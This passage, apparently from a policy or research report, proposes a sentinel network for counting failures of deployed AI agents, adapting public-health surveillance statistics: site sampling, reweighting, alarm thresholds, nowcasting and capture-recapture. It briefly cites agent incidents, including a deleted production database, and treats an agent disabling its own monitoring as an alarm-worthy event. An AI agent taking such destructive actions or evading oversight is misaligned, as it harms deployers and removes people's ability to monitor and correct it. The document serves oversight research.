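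The deployer should probably be responsible for the record, with its suppliers filling in as much as they can. Agent software would enter the technical fields, a monitoring vendor would count tasks and tool calls, and someone at the deployer would decide whether a failure had occurred and how serious it was. This is much easier when one company fills every role, as OpenAI does when it monitors its own coding agents. Most deployers would need contracts that give them access to their suppliers' data. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor deployed AI as an open question.

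## Choosing sites that represent all deployers

Good records show how often agents fail at a network's own members. Whether that rate holds for other deployers depends on how the network recruited its members. Public agencies have mostly drawn sites at random, accepted volunteers, or picked the sites that add the most information.

### Random selection within strata

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counts injuries from products such as lawn mowers and toys using a sample of hospitals called the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). CPSC draws the sample from a *sampling frame*, a list of every unit that could be chosen. According to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*, the current frame is a 2020 list of 4,723 emergency departments, which handled about 156 million visits. CPSC sorts these departments into five *strata*, or groups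 of similar hospitals, and samples each stratum separately.

| Stratum | Hospitals on the list | Hospitals in the sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 |

The weight is the number of hospitals on the list divided by the number in the sample. Each small hospital in the sample stands for about 69 small hospitals, so one injury there adds about 69 to the national estimate. CPSC then scales the weights so that the sample's total visits match the known national total. If a hospital stops reporting, its weight drops to zero and the weights of the others in its stratum rise to compensate. If 11 of the 43 small hospitals were missing, for example, each of the other 32 would stand for about 93.

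Because CPSC knows each hospital's chance of selection, it can calculate a margin of error for a national total. For 2023 the sample contained 6,099 injuries involving toys, from which CPSC estimated 184,621 nationwide, with a 95% confidence interval of about 142,000 to 227,000.

That interval accounts for random sampling error but not for hospitals' refusals to take part. When a hospital leaves, CPSC asks the nearest hospital in the same stratum, then the next nearest, until one agrees. The more often this happens, the more the sample is made up of hospitals that are willing to take part. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that only about 70 hospitals in 36 states now take part, although the sample was designed to include 100. In July, CPSC (2026) announced a replacement system, which it expects to be fully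 in effect by the beginning of 2027. A contractor would filter electronic records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states, so hospital staff would no longer have to review them by hand.

China has tried both volunteers and random selection. In the 1980s its network of disease surveillance points covered about 10 million people, under 1% of the population, in places that had volunteered. These people tended to be better off than average, and statistical adjustment did not remove the bias. In 1989, officials began selecting a new sample by grouping localities into strata and drawing 145 at random. The sample's population was similar in structure to the one in the national census. Officials also survey the points every year for births, deaths and infections that the reports missed, because random selection doesn't ensure that a site reports everything.

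### Volunteers

ILINet, the US network of flu clinics, depends on volunteers. The CDC advises each state to recruit one regularly reporting provider per 250,000 residents, with a minimum of ten, and leaves the recruiting to the states. *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012) describes how Texas officials look for providers in cities of at least 100,000 people but also accept others. The state had 205 providers in the 2009/10 season, and only about half of them reported in most weeks.

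This makes comparisons between places risky. In *Is there really more flu in the south?*, Baltrusaitis, Vespignani and colleagues (2019) point out that the network's make-up varies by state, which leads to different measures of flu-like illness between regions. A state whose volunteers are mainly paediatricians could appear to have more flu than a neighbour with the same amount. Comparing banks with retailers in an AI network could mislead in a similar way if cautious banks joined and cautious retailers did not.

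France's Réseau Sentinelles, which issues a weekly report and epidemic alerts, has relied on volunteer doctors since 1984. Its 1,314 general practitioners and 116 paediatricians make up 2.1% and 4.3% of those working in metropolitan France. It is hard to judge the network's accuracy from these percentages alone. A random 2% of doctors would be an excellent sample, but volunteers may be more conscientious than other doctors, and so might see different patients or diagnose them differently.

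Data from volunteer sites directly support conclusions only about those sites. Applying the results to all sites requires assuming that volunteers resemble non-volunteers, at least within groups such as small rural practices.

### Sites chosen for coverage

If organisers can decide whom to approach, they can look for sites that fill gaps. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level*, did this for Iowa with a *maximal coverage model*, which looks for the set of sites that puts the most people within a fixed distance of one, in this case 20 miles. Finding the perfect set takes too long when there are many candidates, so Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013), in *How many suffice?*, describe a shortcut:

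1. For each candidate site, count the people within range whom no chosen site covers yet.
2. Add the site with the highest count.
3. Recount and repeat until the network is full.

This *greedy* method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

In Iowa, the first site covered 15% of the population, the second raised coverage to 25%, and each later site added less. The state's 22 volunteer sites covered 56%. Ten chosen sites would have covered as many people, and 22 chosen sites would have covered more than 75%.

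A clinic may miss flu cases among people who live nearby, so Fairchild and colleagues tested how many cases such networks would catch. They used two million billing records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to simulate where each patient would seek care. By then Iowa's network had 19 sites.

| Network of 19 sites | Share of cases caught | Correlation with all cases over time |
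|---|---|---|
| Existing volunteers | 24.2% | 0.98 |
| Chosen for coverage | 28.5% | 0.99 |
| Random (average) | 13.7% | 0.97 |

Random selection did badly on the first measure because a random site is as likely to be a village clinic as a city hospital. But a network that catches few cases can still measure the rate well if its operators know how many patients its sites saw and can weight the sites. All three networks tracked the timing of the season almost perfectly, and even two well-placed sites reached a correlation of 0.9.

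Scarpino and colleagues designed a network of providers in Texas to estimate the state's hospitalisations for flu and pneumonia. Their algorithm chooses from simulated providers, one in each ZIP code, with reporting gaps and errors like those of real Texas providers. At each step it adds the provider whose weekly reports most improve a regression estimate of hospitalisations. The resulting network estimated hospitalisations better than the actual 2008 network or one of the same size chosen for coverage.

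Only two of its first ten sites were in major population centres. Flu rises and falls together in the big Texan cities, so a clinic in San Antonio also provides information about Dallas, and a second urban clinic adds little. The advantage persisted when Scarpino and colleagues designed networks with data from 2001 to 2007 and used them to predict 2008. Performance levelled off at around 100 providers, by which point the regression probably had too many inputs for its 222 weeks of data.

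The Texas method can't yet choose sites for an AI network, because it needs an independent record of what it predicts, and no record of agent failures is comparable to hospital admissions. The Iowa method needs only a map of the population. For agents, the map would list each kind of work, such as issuing refunds with access to a payment account, and its volume. A site would cover a kind of work if it did enough of that work to notice failures. The Texas result is still a useful warning about redundancy. If ten software companies run the same coding agent in much the same way, the tenth adds little, and a medical practice that books appointments with an agent may add more.

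### What reweighting can repair

An AI network would probably begin with volunteers, and large firms may find it easier to take part. Suppose that agents fail once per 100,000 tasks at large firms and four times per 100,000 at small firms. Suppose also that each group does half of all agent tasks, but large firms supply 90% of the network's tasks.

| Invented example | Large firms | Small firms | Both |
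|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all agent tasks | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Tasks in the network | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures in the network | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Failures per 100,000 tasks in the network | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

The raw rate of 1.3 is about half the true one. To correct it, analysts calculate the rate in each group separately and combine the two according to the groups' shares of all tasks:

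0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 failures per 100,000 tasks

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Most of the estimate now comes from 40 failures at small firms, each counted five times as heavily as it would be without weighting. If failures are independent, the standard error is about 0.32 failures per 100,000 tasks, twice what it would be if the network's 10 million tasks were split evenly between the groups. The analysts also need an outside source to establish that small firms do half the work.

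Reweighting works here because small members' agents fail as often as those of small firms in general. Suppose instead that the small firms that join are unusually careful and their agents fail only twice per 100,000 tasks, while the average for all small firms is still four. The reweighted estimate becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, well below the true 2.5, and the error can't be detected from the network's data. This bias is plausible because a firm that volunteers to record its failures may also write tighter instructions and grant fewer permissions. The estimate could also be too high if firms joined because their agents had been causing trouble.

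Finer groups would help somewhat. Analysts could separate firms that require approval for irreversible actions from those that don't. They would then need to know what share of all agent work happens under each policy, and firms within each group would still differ somewhat in how careful they are.

### Why more volunteers may not help

It is tempting to think that a big enough network would make this problem go away. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard University, showed why it may not in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). For any sample, random or not, the difference between the sample's average and the population's is exactly:

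error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies across the population, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average and differs from zero only by chance. Among volunteers, ρ can remain above or below zero no matter how many join.

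Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice in a large survey, and the correlation between voting for Trump and reporting a choice was only about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400. Because the other 99% are unobserved, the square root in the formula multiplies the small correlation by about ten.

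The same formula applies to the careful small firms. Suppose small firms' agents carry out 500 million tasks a month, of which the network sees 1 million. If the network estimates 2 failures per 100,000 tasks when the true rate is 4, the correlation is about −0.00014, which is too small for anyone to notice. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would typically be as close to the truth, because it would contain about four failures on average, give or take two.

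Recruiting ten times as many equally careful small firms would leave the network's estimate at 2 but shrink its 95% confidence interval from about 1.2–3.1 to 1.7–2.3, so analysts would become more confident in a wrong answer. A random sample of the same 10 million tasks would give about 4, with a standard error of 0.2.

*Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* (Scarpino, Scott and colleagues, 2020) used ILINet to forecast flu hospitalisations around Dallas and Fort Worth. The forecasts were worst for the poorest quarter of ZIP codes, where the need for surveillance was greatest because people went to hospital with flu two to three times as often as in the richest quarter. Adding emergency department records and Google's search data did not close the gap. Some of the gap may be because error was measured per resident, which left more room for error in areas with more hospitalisations.

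### A list of deployers to draw from

Random selection would deal with both kinds of bias, as long as most of the selected firms agreed to take part. But it requires a list of organisations that run agents, and no such list is public, let alone one that includes their monthly task counts.

Organisers could start with developers' customer lists, but these show who pays for a model, which may not be who deploys the agent. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it would probably have appeared among Cursor's customers and not Anthropic's. Organisers would therefore have to merge lists from developers, makers of agent software and cloud companies. They would also have to remove duplicates, because a firm that buys from three suppliers would appear three times and be more likely to be selected.

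The best public evidence on what agents do comes from the tools people build for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to software and data. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. About half the downloads with a known location came from the United States.

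Download counts are a poor substitute for task counts. Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers, and a download records only an installation, after which an agent may call the tool many times or never. Download counts also miss tools that run remotely or come from a company's private copy. Stein therefore warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies use in routine production.

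Other sources show quite different task mixes. Stein compares the downloads with OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, and with Anthropic's API. The comparison also includes Comet, an AI browser that *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied through hundreds of millions of user interactions. The last column below shows the overall failure rate a network would calculate if it used each source's task mix as its weights. It assumes, for illustration, that agents fail 2 times per 100,000 tasks in computer and mathematical work and 6 times per 100,000 in everything else.

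| Source of weights | What it measures | Computer and mathematical work | Estimated failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | Downloads | 92.0% | 2.3 |
| OpenRouter | Text processed | 58.0% | 3.7 |
| Claude API | Usage | 51.7% | 3.9 |
| Comet | Queries | 30.4% | 4.8 |

So the same failure data could produce an overall rate of 2.3 or 4.8. None of the four is a sample of all agent work, and some of the OpenRouter and API activity isn't agent work. Until better figures exist, a network would do better to publish a separate rate for each kind of task than to combine them into one.

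A survey that Stein cites suggests that the downloads understate some kinds of business use. Of the 69 practitioners who said where they deployed agents, 44% named finance and banking, nearly as many as the 48% who named technology. The sample is too small to set precise weights, but it suggests that a sampling frame built from downloads would miss much of what banks do.

The frame would also go out of date quickly. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* says that CPSC enlarged the hospital sample in 1991 and updated it in 1997, and that between updates it can adjust for changing numbers of visits. Agent use changes much faster. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that the number of MCP servers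 able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. A frame drawn up at the start of 2025 would have included almost no payment agents.

The organisers could divide the merged list by monthly volume and by whether agents can take irreversible actions, then invite firms at random within each group. They should publish the share that declined. Developers could help check whether the firms that join are more careful than those that decline, because they see tool calls from both. If members' agents attempted far fewer irreversible actions than those of similar firms that had declined, the network's rate would probably be too low.

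### Deployers that would never join

Some people who run agents will not appear on any such list. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machine, where, as Matias and Zhang note, its developer has trouble observing incidents. An individual who does this has no supplier to pass on an invitation and probably doesn't want to file monthly reports.

Criminals will not report either. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Whoever released such a worm would know how many machines it had attacked, but outsiders would have to work out the number from the victims.

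Firms that keep no logs might be willing to join but would have nothing to send. No one seems to have estimated how many such firms there are. They may well have more failures than firms that keep logs, because a company that cannot see what its agents did will struggle to correct them.

Reweighting cannot fill these gaps. A group's weight is its size divided by the number of its members in the sample, so a group with no members in the sample has no data to weight. Analysts could assume that hobbyists' agents fail as often as those at small firms, but that would be a guess. It would be more honest to state which population the rate describes, such as companies that use commercial models and keep logs. The Observatory's search of X, which picks up posts from individuals running agents at home, could cover part of the remaining gap.

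A sentinel network can still cover some individuals, because people who use a hosted agent such as Meta's Muse leave records with the company that runs it. Meta could report for millions of them as a single site. Firms without logs could become eligible if their agent software kept a basic log by default.

### When a trend is enough

Much of this matters less if the aim is to learn whether agents are getting safer or more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that trends are more robust than absolute values when biases are stable. In the example of the careful volunteers, the network's estimate is 1.5 when the truth is 2.5, or 60% of the true rate. If a new model doubled the failure rate everywhere, the estimate would rise to 3 and the truth to 5, so the network would still measure the relative change correctly.

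This works only if the rates for members and non-members change by the same proportion. They might do so when a model that everyone uses has a fault. But if a cheap new agent became popular with small shops outside the network, the network's trend would stay flat while the national rate rose.

A network's failure rate can change when its membership changes, even if no agent behaves differently. If the network with 90% of its tasks from large firms recruited enough small ones to reach an even split, its raw rate would climb from 1.3 to 2.5. Reweighting by size would correct that, but it would not help if the firms that left differed from others of the same size. Suppose ten small members do equal amounts of work, eight failing twice per 100,000 tasks and two failing 12 times, for an average of 4. If the two worst leave after a bad quarter, the average falls to 2.

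Analysts can guard against this by comparing only the sites that reported in both periods. The eight remaining firms had a failure rate of 2 in both, so the apparent improvement disappears. But if the two firms left because their agents had suddenly become worse, this comparison would miss it, so the network should ask departing members for a final report.

Some evidence from flu surveillance favors keeping the same sites for years. In *Deploying digital health data to optimize influenza surveillance*, Lee, Arab and colleagues (2018) removed US counties from records of 2.5 billion medical visits to imitate smaller networks. When the same counties reported every year, estimates of how severe each flu season was stayed close to those from the full data even with 80% of counties removed. When the reporting counties changed, the estimates stopped being close somewhere between 60% and 80% removal.

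Lee and colleagues favour fixed sites on these grounds, but changing sites did better in another of their tests. The correlation between their estimates and the data they had removed was 0.56 for fixed counties and 0.81 for changing ones. This is probably because a changing network eventually observes most counties, while a fixed network never observes the ones it leaves out. As a compromise, an AI network could keep most of its members from year to year and replace a few on a schedule. Members who leave on a schedule are less likely to distort the trend than members who leave when things go wrong.

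Early warning depends less on representative sites than the network's other uses do. Samples from two Californian children revealed the 2009 flu strain, though the children were not representative of Americans. To notice a new kind of agent failure, the network needs at least one site where the failure can occur and someone there who recognises it as odd. A network of only software companies might spot a fault in a coding agent within days but never see one in agents that issue refunds.

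The organisers can therefore include extra sites from rare kinds of work without biasing the overall rate, if they weight those sites correctly. NEISS does this with children's hospitals. It samples about one in eight of them, compared with one in 69 small hospitals, and gives each a correspondingly lower weight.

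## Network size, speed of warning and the share of failures missed

A network whose members resemble other deployers can still be too small. The number of members it needs depends on how rare the failures are and how quickly people need to hear about them. In the example network, 200 deployers run 10 million agent tasks a month. About 100 of those tasks end in a serious failure, and the detectors and reviewers catch 60 of them.

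### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose one kind of failure, such as an agent paying the same invoice hundreds of times, occurs once per 100 million tasks. The network runs 120 million tasks a year, so it will average 1.2 of these failures a year. Some years will have two or three, and others none.

The chance of having none is the chance that the first task avoids the failure, times the chance that the second does, and so on through 120 million tasks. For rare events this long product is almost exactly e^(−expected number), where e is a constant of about 2.718. So:

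chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number)

With 1.2 expected cases a year, there is a 70% chance that the failure happens at least once somewhere in the network. The detectors catch only 60% of failures, so the expected number of detected cases is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, which gives a 51% chance of detecting at least one in a year. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had only a 33% chance of seeing any of the Johnson & Johnson clots, based on 0.4 expected cases.

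| Members | Tasks a year | Chance of detecting the failure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 million | 16% |
| 200 | 120 million | 51% |
| 800 | 480 million | 94% |

Improving detectors may cost less than adding members. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 90% would increase the 200-member network's chance of detecting at least one failure in a year from 51% to 66%. The formula also assumes that failures occur independently. If the same 1.2 failures a year always came in batches of four, perhaps each caused by one bad configuration file, the chance of at least one failure occurring in a given year would drop from 70% to 26%.

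A year with no detections is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If three detections were expected, there would still be a 5% chance of getting none, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. This leads to the *rule of three*: after zero events in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ n. For 120 million tasks, the limit is one detected failure per 40 million tasks, or one actual failure per 24 million after dividing by the sensitivity of 0.6. A failure that happens five times a year could therefore go undetected for a whole year. For an average member, a month of 50,000 tasks with no detections only rules out rates above 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the network's overall rate of serious failures.

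*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, of any report of zero harm from a medicine, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. Published results on AI systems sometimes omit how much testing was done. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results from AI developers and notes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero. One OpenAI result in the audit came from repeated attempts at a single task. A thousand such attempts provide little evidence about performance across different tasks, so using n = 1,000 in the rule of three would overstate how much the result rules out.

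All of this concerns a failure that somebody has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers the chance that the next input produces a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can't set a useful limit on that chance in advance, because there might be a vast number of kinds of failure, each extremely rare, but they can calculate a limit from the data as they collect it.

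A simpler method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of observed failures that are the only one of their kind. If 6 of a network's first 60 failures were one-offs, about 10% of the next failures it detects should be of a new kind. Both methods assume that the tasks keep coming from the same mix. A new model or payment tool changes the mix, so the old estimate no longer applies.

### When a rise should set off an alarm

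For more common failures, the problem is telling a real rise from an ordinary bad month. If failures occur independently, the variance of a monthly count equals its average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 60 detected failures a month it is about 7.7. A common rule raises an alarm when a count exceeds the average by three standard deviations:

threshold = 60 + 3 × √60 ≈ 83

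An ordinary month would exceed the threshold by chance about 0.2% of the time. If the failure rate rose 39%, the expected count would reach the threshold. With 50 members the rate would have to rise 77%, and with 800 members only 19%.

Real counts usually vary more than this. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* describes the usual remedy in disease surveillance, which is to estimate how many times larger than the average the variance is and to set the threshold accordingly. If agent failures cluster so that the variance is four times larger, the standard deviation doubles:

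threshold = 60 + 3 × √(4 × 60) ≈ 106

| | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 15.5 |
| Alarm threshold | 83 | 106 |
| Chance of an alarm in the first month if the failure rate doubles | Over 99% | About 72% |

An organiser who overlooked the clustering and kept the threshold at 83 would get a false alarm in about 7% of ordinary months, or nearly one a year. A network would watch many counts at once, so false alarms would add up. Applying the three-standard-deviation rule to each site separately would produce far too many. An average site has 0.3 detected failures a month, so two in one month would trigger the alarm, and this would happen by chance at about seven of the 200 sites every month.

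The system for England and Wales has lived with this problem since the early 1990s. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe how it screens weekly counts of more than 2,000 organisms. It ignores an organism unless at least five cases have appeared in four weeks, although any case of certain dangerous diseases still requires investigation. It then ranks the alarms by an *exceedance score*:

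score = (count − expected count) ÷ (threshold − expected count)

A score of 1 or more means somebody should take a closer look. In the example network, a month with 100 detected failures would score 1.7 if failures were independent, but 0.9 if they clustered. An AI network could use the same ranking, except for events so serious that a single one warrants a closer look, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring.

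Another approach is to analyse all the sites together while allowing each its own normal level. Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023), in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, did this for sick leave at 1,376 French companies and detected the effect of COVID-19. They also tested their method on simulated data from 50 sites. In one scenario it raised false alarms in about 2.5% of site-weeks, compared with 17% for a leading method that treats each site separately. It detected only about half of surges of three standard deviations, but nearly all surges of eight or more.

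These methods need a long, stable history. The simulations included five years of baseline data, and Duchemin and colleagues leave the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline so that a new outbreak cannot distort it. Many AI deployers would have been running a different model 26 weeks ago. An AI network would probably have to use a shorter baseline and wider thresholds, and rely more on comparing old and new models that run side by side.

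### Reports that arrive late

*Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against monthly counts when early detection is a goal. Weekly counts would give faster warning, but each contains less information. The example network would normally detect about 14 failures a week, and the alarm threshold would be 25 if failures were independent. A doubled failure rate would then have about a 65% chance of setting off the alarm in the first week. With the fourfold variance, the threshold would rise to 36 and the chance in any one week would fall to about 20%.

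*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found a similar trade-off for a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. Allowing for clustering reduced false alarms at a given sensitivity, but simpler methods could signal an outbreak earlier.

Late reports make recent counts look too low. A reviewer at one site may confirm a failure the same day, while another takes six weeks. The delays in public sources vary even more: Abraham and colleagues give a mean of 170 days for self-driving car incidents and a median of one day for recent deepfake incidents. Correcting for reports that have not arrived yet is called *nowcasting*. In its simplest form:

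estimated total = reports so far ÷ share that has usually arrived by now

Suppose sites have sent 45 reports by the end of the month, when half the eventual total has usually arrived. The nowcast is then 90, which is above the average of 60, even though the raw count is below it.

An analyst should compare the 45 reports with the 30 that usually arrive by that date, not the nowcast of 90 with the threshold of 83, because the nowcast doubles the random variation along with the count. The threshold for the reports received so far is 30 + 3 × √30 ≈ 46, so the month falls just short of an alarm, and the analyst should check again in a week.

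Nowcasting also depends on delays staying the same. A serious fault would produce flags faster than reviewers could check them, so delays would grow and the nowcast would be too low. Sites could reduce this problem by reporting their number of unreviewed flags along with their confirmed failures.

### One faulty release at many sites

Failures cluster partly because deployers share models and agent software, so one faulty release can raise failures at many sites at once. Statisticians express the effect on a sample as an *effective number of sites*:

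effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the actual number of sites and r is the correlation between the monthly counts of any two. With r at only 0.015, the 200 sites provide about as much information as 50 independent ones, which alone would produce the fourfold variance assumed above. Doubling the membership to 400 would raise the effective number only to 57, and it could not exceed 67 however many sites joined. For measuring a long-run failure rate, a network would gain more from adding sites that use different models and agent software than from adding another hundred that use the same ones.

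The correlation helps with early warning because a few sites can detect a fault before it reaches the rest. If a new release introduces a failure that occurs once per 10,000 tasks, and ten average members install it first, they would run about 16,700 tasks a day in total and their detectors would catch about one failure a day. They would have a 95% chance of at least one detection within three days, whereas a single member would need a month to have the same chance. If the other 190 members had installed the release at the same time, they would have had about 95 failures in those three days.

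This benefit depends on members updating at different times and reporting quickly. Members can't update at different times if the developer changes a hosted model for everyone at once. Findings sent at the end of the month would arrive too late to warn anyone, so new or severe failures need a separate channel with a deadline of about a day.

The network can distinguish a shared fault from a local one by counting affected sites as well as failures. In an ordinary month, about 52 of the 200 sites would detect at least one failure. If the failure rate doubled everywhere, total failures detected would rise from 60 to 120 and the number of affected sites to about 90. If one badly configured site had 60 extra failures, the total would also be 120, but the number of affected sites would stay near 52.

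Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that agents from different organisations can cause failures by interacting, and that no one organisation's controls can prevent them. If one member's purchasing agent and another's sales agent led each other into a bad contract, both members might report it, and the network would have to recognise that the two reports described the same event. Or each member might see only its own agent behaving normally and report nothing.

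### Estimating what two lists missed

Sites can measure a detector's sensitivity by planting failures or auditing samples, but both methods have weaknesses. *Capture–recapture* is a separate check that ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many in a second catch are marked.

For agents, the two catches would be two lists of incidents at the same deployers over the same month. Suppose the network's detectors find 60 incidents, and reports from employees and customers produce 30, of which 6 are also on the network's list. The network therefore caught 6 of the 30, or 20%. If it caught 20% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300. That simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so epidemiologists often use *Chapman's estimator*:

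total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1

= 61 × 31 ÷ 7 − 1 ≈ 269

The two lists contain 84 different incidents, so about 185 would be on neither. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only 6 matches. The interval formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a 95% range of about 114 to 424 for the total number of incidents.

This result would imply that the example network's detectors catch 22% of incidents, when the organisers believed they caught 60%. If they did catch 60%, about 18 of the 30 incidents on the second list should also be on the first, and Chapman's estimator would give a total of about 98. An overlap of 6 would mean either that the detectors miss far more than the organisers thought or that the two lists don't meet the method's assumptions.

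The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. According to the review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, positive dependence makes the estimated total too low, and negative dependence makes it too high. Dramatic failures such as a wiped database would create positive dependence, because detectors and employees both catch them. Negative dependence could arise if employees didn't report incidents that they saw the network had already logged. The review recommends at least three sources, because nobody can assess the dependence between two lists without a third.

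Matching errors can be just as damaging. If analysts failed to recognise 3 of the 6 matches, the estimate would rise from 269 to 472. Posts on X would be especially hard to match, because employees rarely name the company whose agent failed.

The method works better with large lists and good identifiers. In *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* (2021), Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues compared 11,017 cases at the national reference centre with 4,548 from a sentinel network of laboratories. They matched 3,869 by date of birth, sex and postcode, and estimated that there were 12,950 diagnosed cases in total. By that estimate, the sentinel network had found 35% of diagnosed cases and the reference centre 85%. A separate survey of almost all the country's laboratories gave a similar share for the reference centre, 83% for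 2019. The sentinel network's annual trends resembled the reference centre's, even though it missed nearly two thirds of cases.

Organisers can make the lists independent by design if the second is a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this sample an *anchor stream*. The first list can be as unrepresentative as it likes, because a simple estimator corrects for what it missed:

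total = cases on the first list + (cases found only in the sample ÷ share sampled)

The audit of a random fifth of the risky unflagged tasks is an anchor stream for those tasks. It found 4 failures, which suggests 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 among all the risky unflagged tasks. This raises the estimate from 60 to 80, not counting failures missed among ordinary tasks.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out three conditions for a valid anchor stream. Organisers have to draw the sample after the first list closes, almost everyone sampled has to take part, and the test has to classify cases correctly. The first two conditions are easy to meet with stored traces, since a company's consent to an audit covers all the traces sampled from it. The third is harder, because reviewers will disagree about some failures.

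### A pilot against passive collection

None of these calculations shows that a network would work better than reading the news. A fair test would use both methods at the same time on similar groups of deployers. Vermont ran a similar test for infectious diseases, described in *Comparison of an active and passive surveillance system of primary care providers* (Vogt, LaRue and colleagues, 1983). For a year from June 1980, the state health department telephoned a randomly chosen half of primary care practices to ask about hepatitis, measles, rubella and salmonellosis, and left the other half to report unprompted. The practices it telephoned sent twice as many reports per patient seen, and their reports were more complete.

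A pilot for AI agents could recruit 40 volunteer deployers for six months and randomly assign 20 as sentinel sites, which would search their agents' traces for failures. The other 20 would keep their traces but not search them. Employees and customers of all 40 could report failures through an open form. A separate team, with no access to the sites' findings, would look for public accounts of failures at the same companies in news stories, social media and incident databases. At the end, reviewers would audit random samples of traces from both groups.

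At the rates in the example, each group would run 6 million tasks and have about 60 serious failures. The sentinel sites would detect about 36. Public sources that recorded 1% of failures would probably contain one or none from either group. Even if the open form caught 20%, or 12 failures per group, the difference from 36 would be too large to be due to chance. The pilot could not test detection of very rare failures, since the sentinel sites would have less than a 4% chance of detecting a type of failure that occurs once per 100 million tasks.

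The organisers could use five attributes from the CDC's guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, along with cost, to score the sentinel sites, the open form and the public search.

| Attribute | What the pilot would measure | Result that would count against a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the estimated total that each method finds | Little or no advantage over the open form |
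| Predictive value | Share of reports that independent reviewers confirm | Many reported failures turn out to be harmless |
| Timeliness | Days from the agent's action to a report, and to a fix | Public accounts usually appear first |
| Representativeness | Match between reported failures and those in the random audit | Whole types of failure or task are missing |
| Acceptability | Share of invited companies that join, and of monthly returns that arrive complete | Companies decline or stop reporting |
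| Cost | Staff hours and money per confirmed failure | High cost with no change in anyone's decisions |

The network would probably catch a larger share of failures, but whether it would catch them sooner is much less certain. The CDC cites a controlled trial in which active surveillance found more cases but did not find them sooner. Crane posted about the PocketOS deletion the day after it happened, sooner than any monthly return could have reported it. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues) recommends recording the date of each step between exposure and response, which would show where delays occur. For agents, the steps would include the action, the flag, the reviewer's decision, the report, the alarm and the first attempt at a fix.

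Six months may pass without a real surge, so the organisers would have to test the alarms with artificial ones. Enki and colleagues separated each disease's record into ordinary cases and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back, which gave them realistic data with outbreaks at known times. The pilot will not have years of records, but analysts could add bursts of failures of known size to the real weekly counts and measure how many bursts the alarms catch, and how soon.

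The comparison should also record the kinds of failure that only one method found, because scoring only by the network's case definitions would favour the network.

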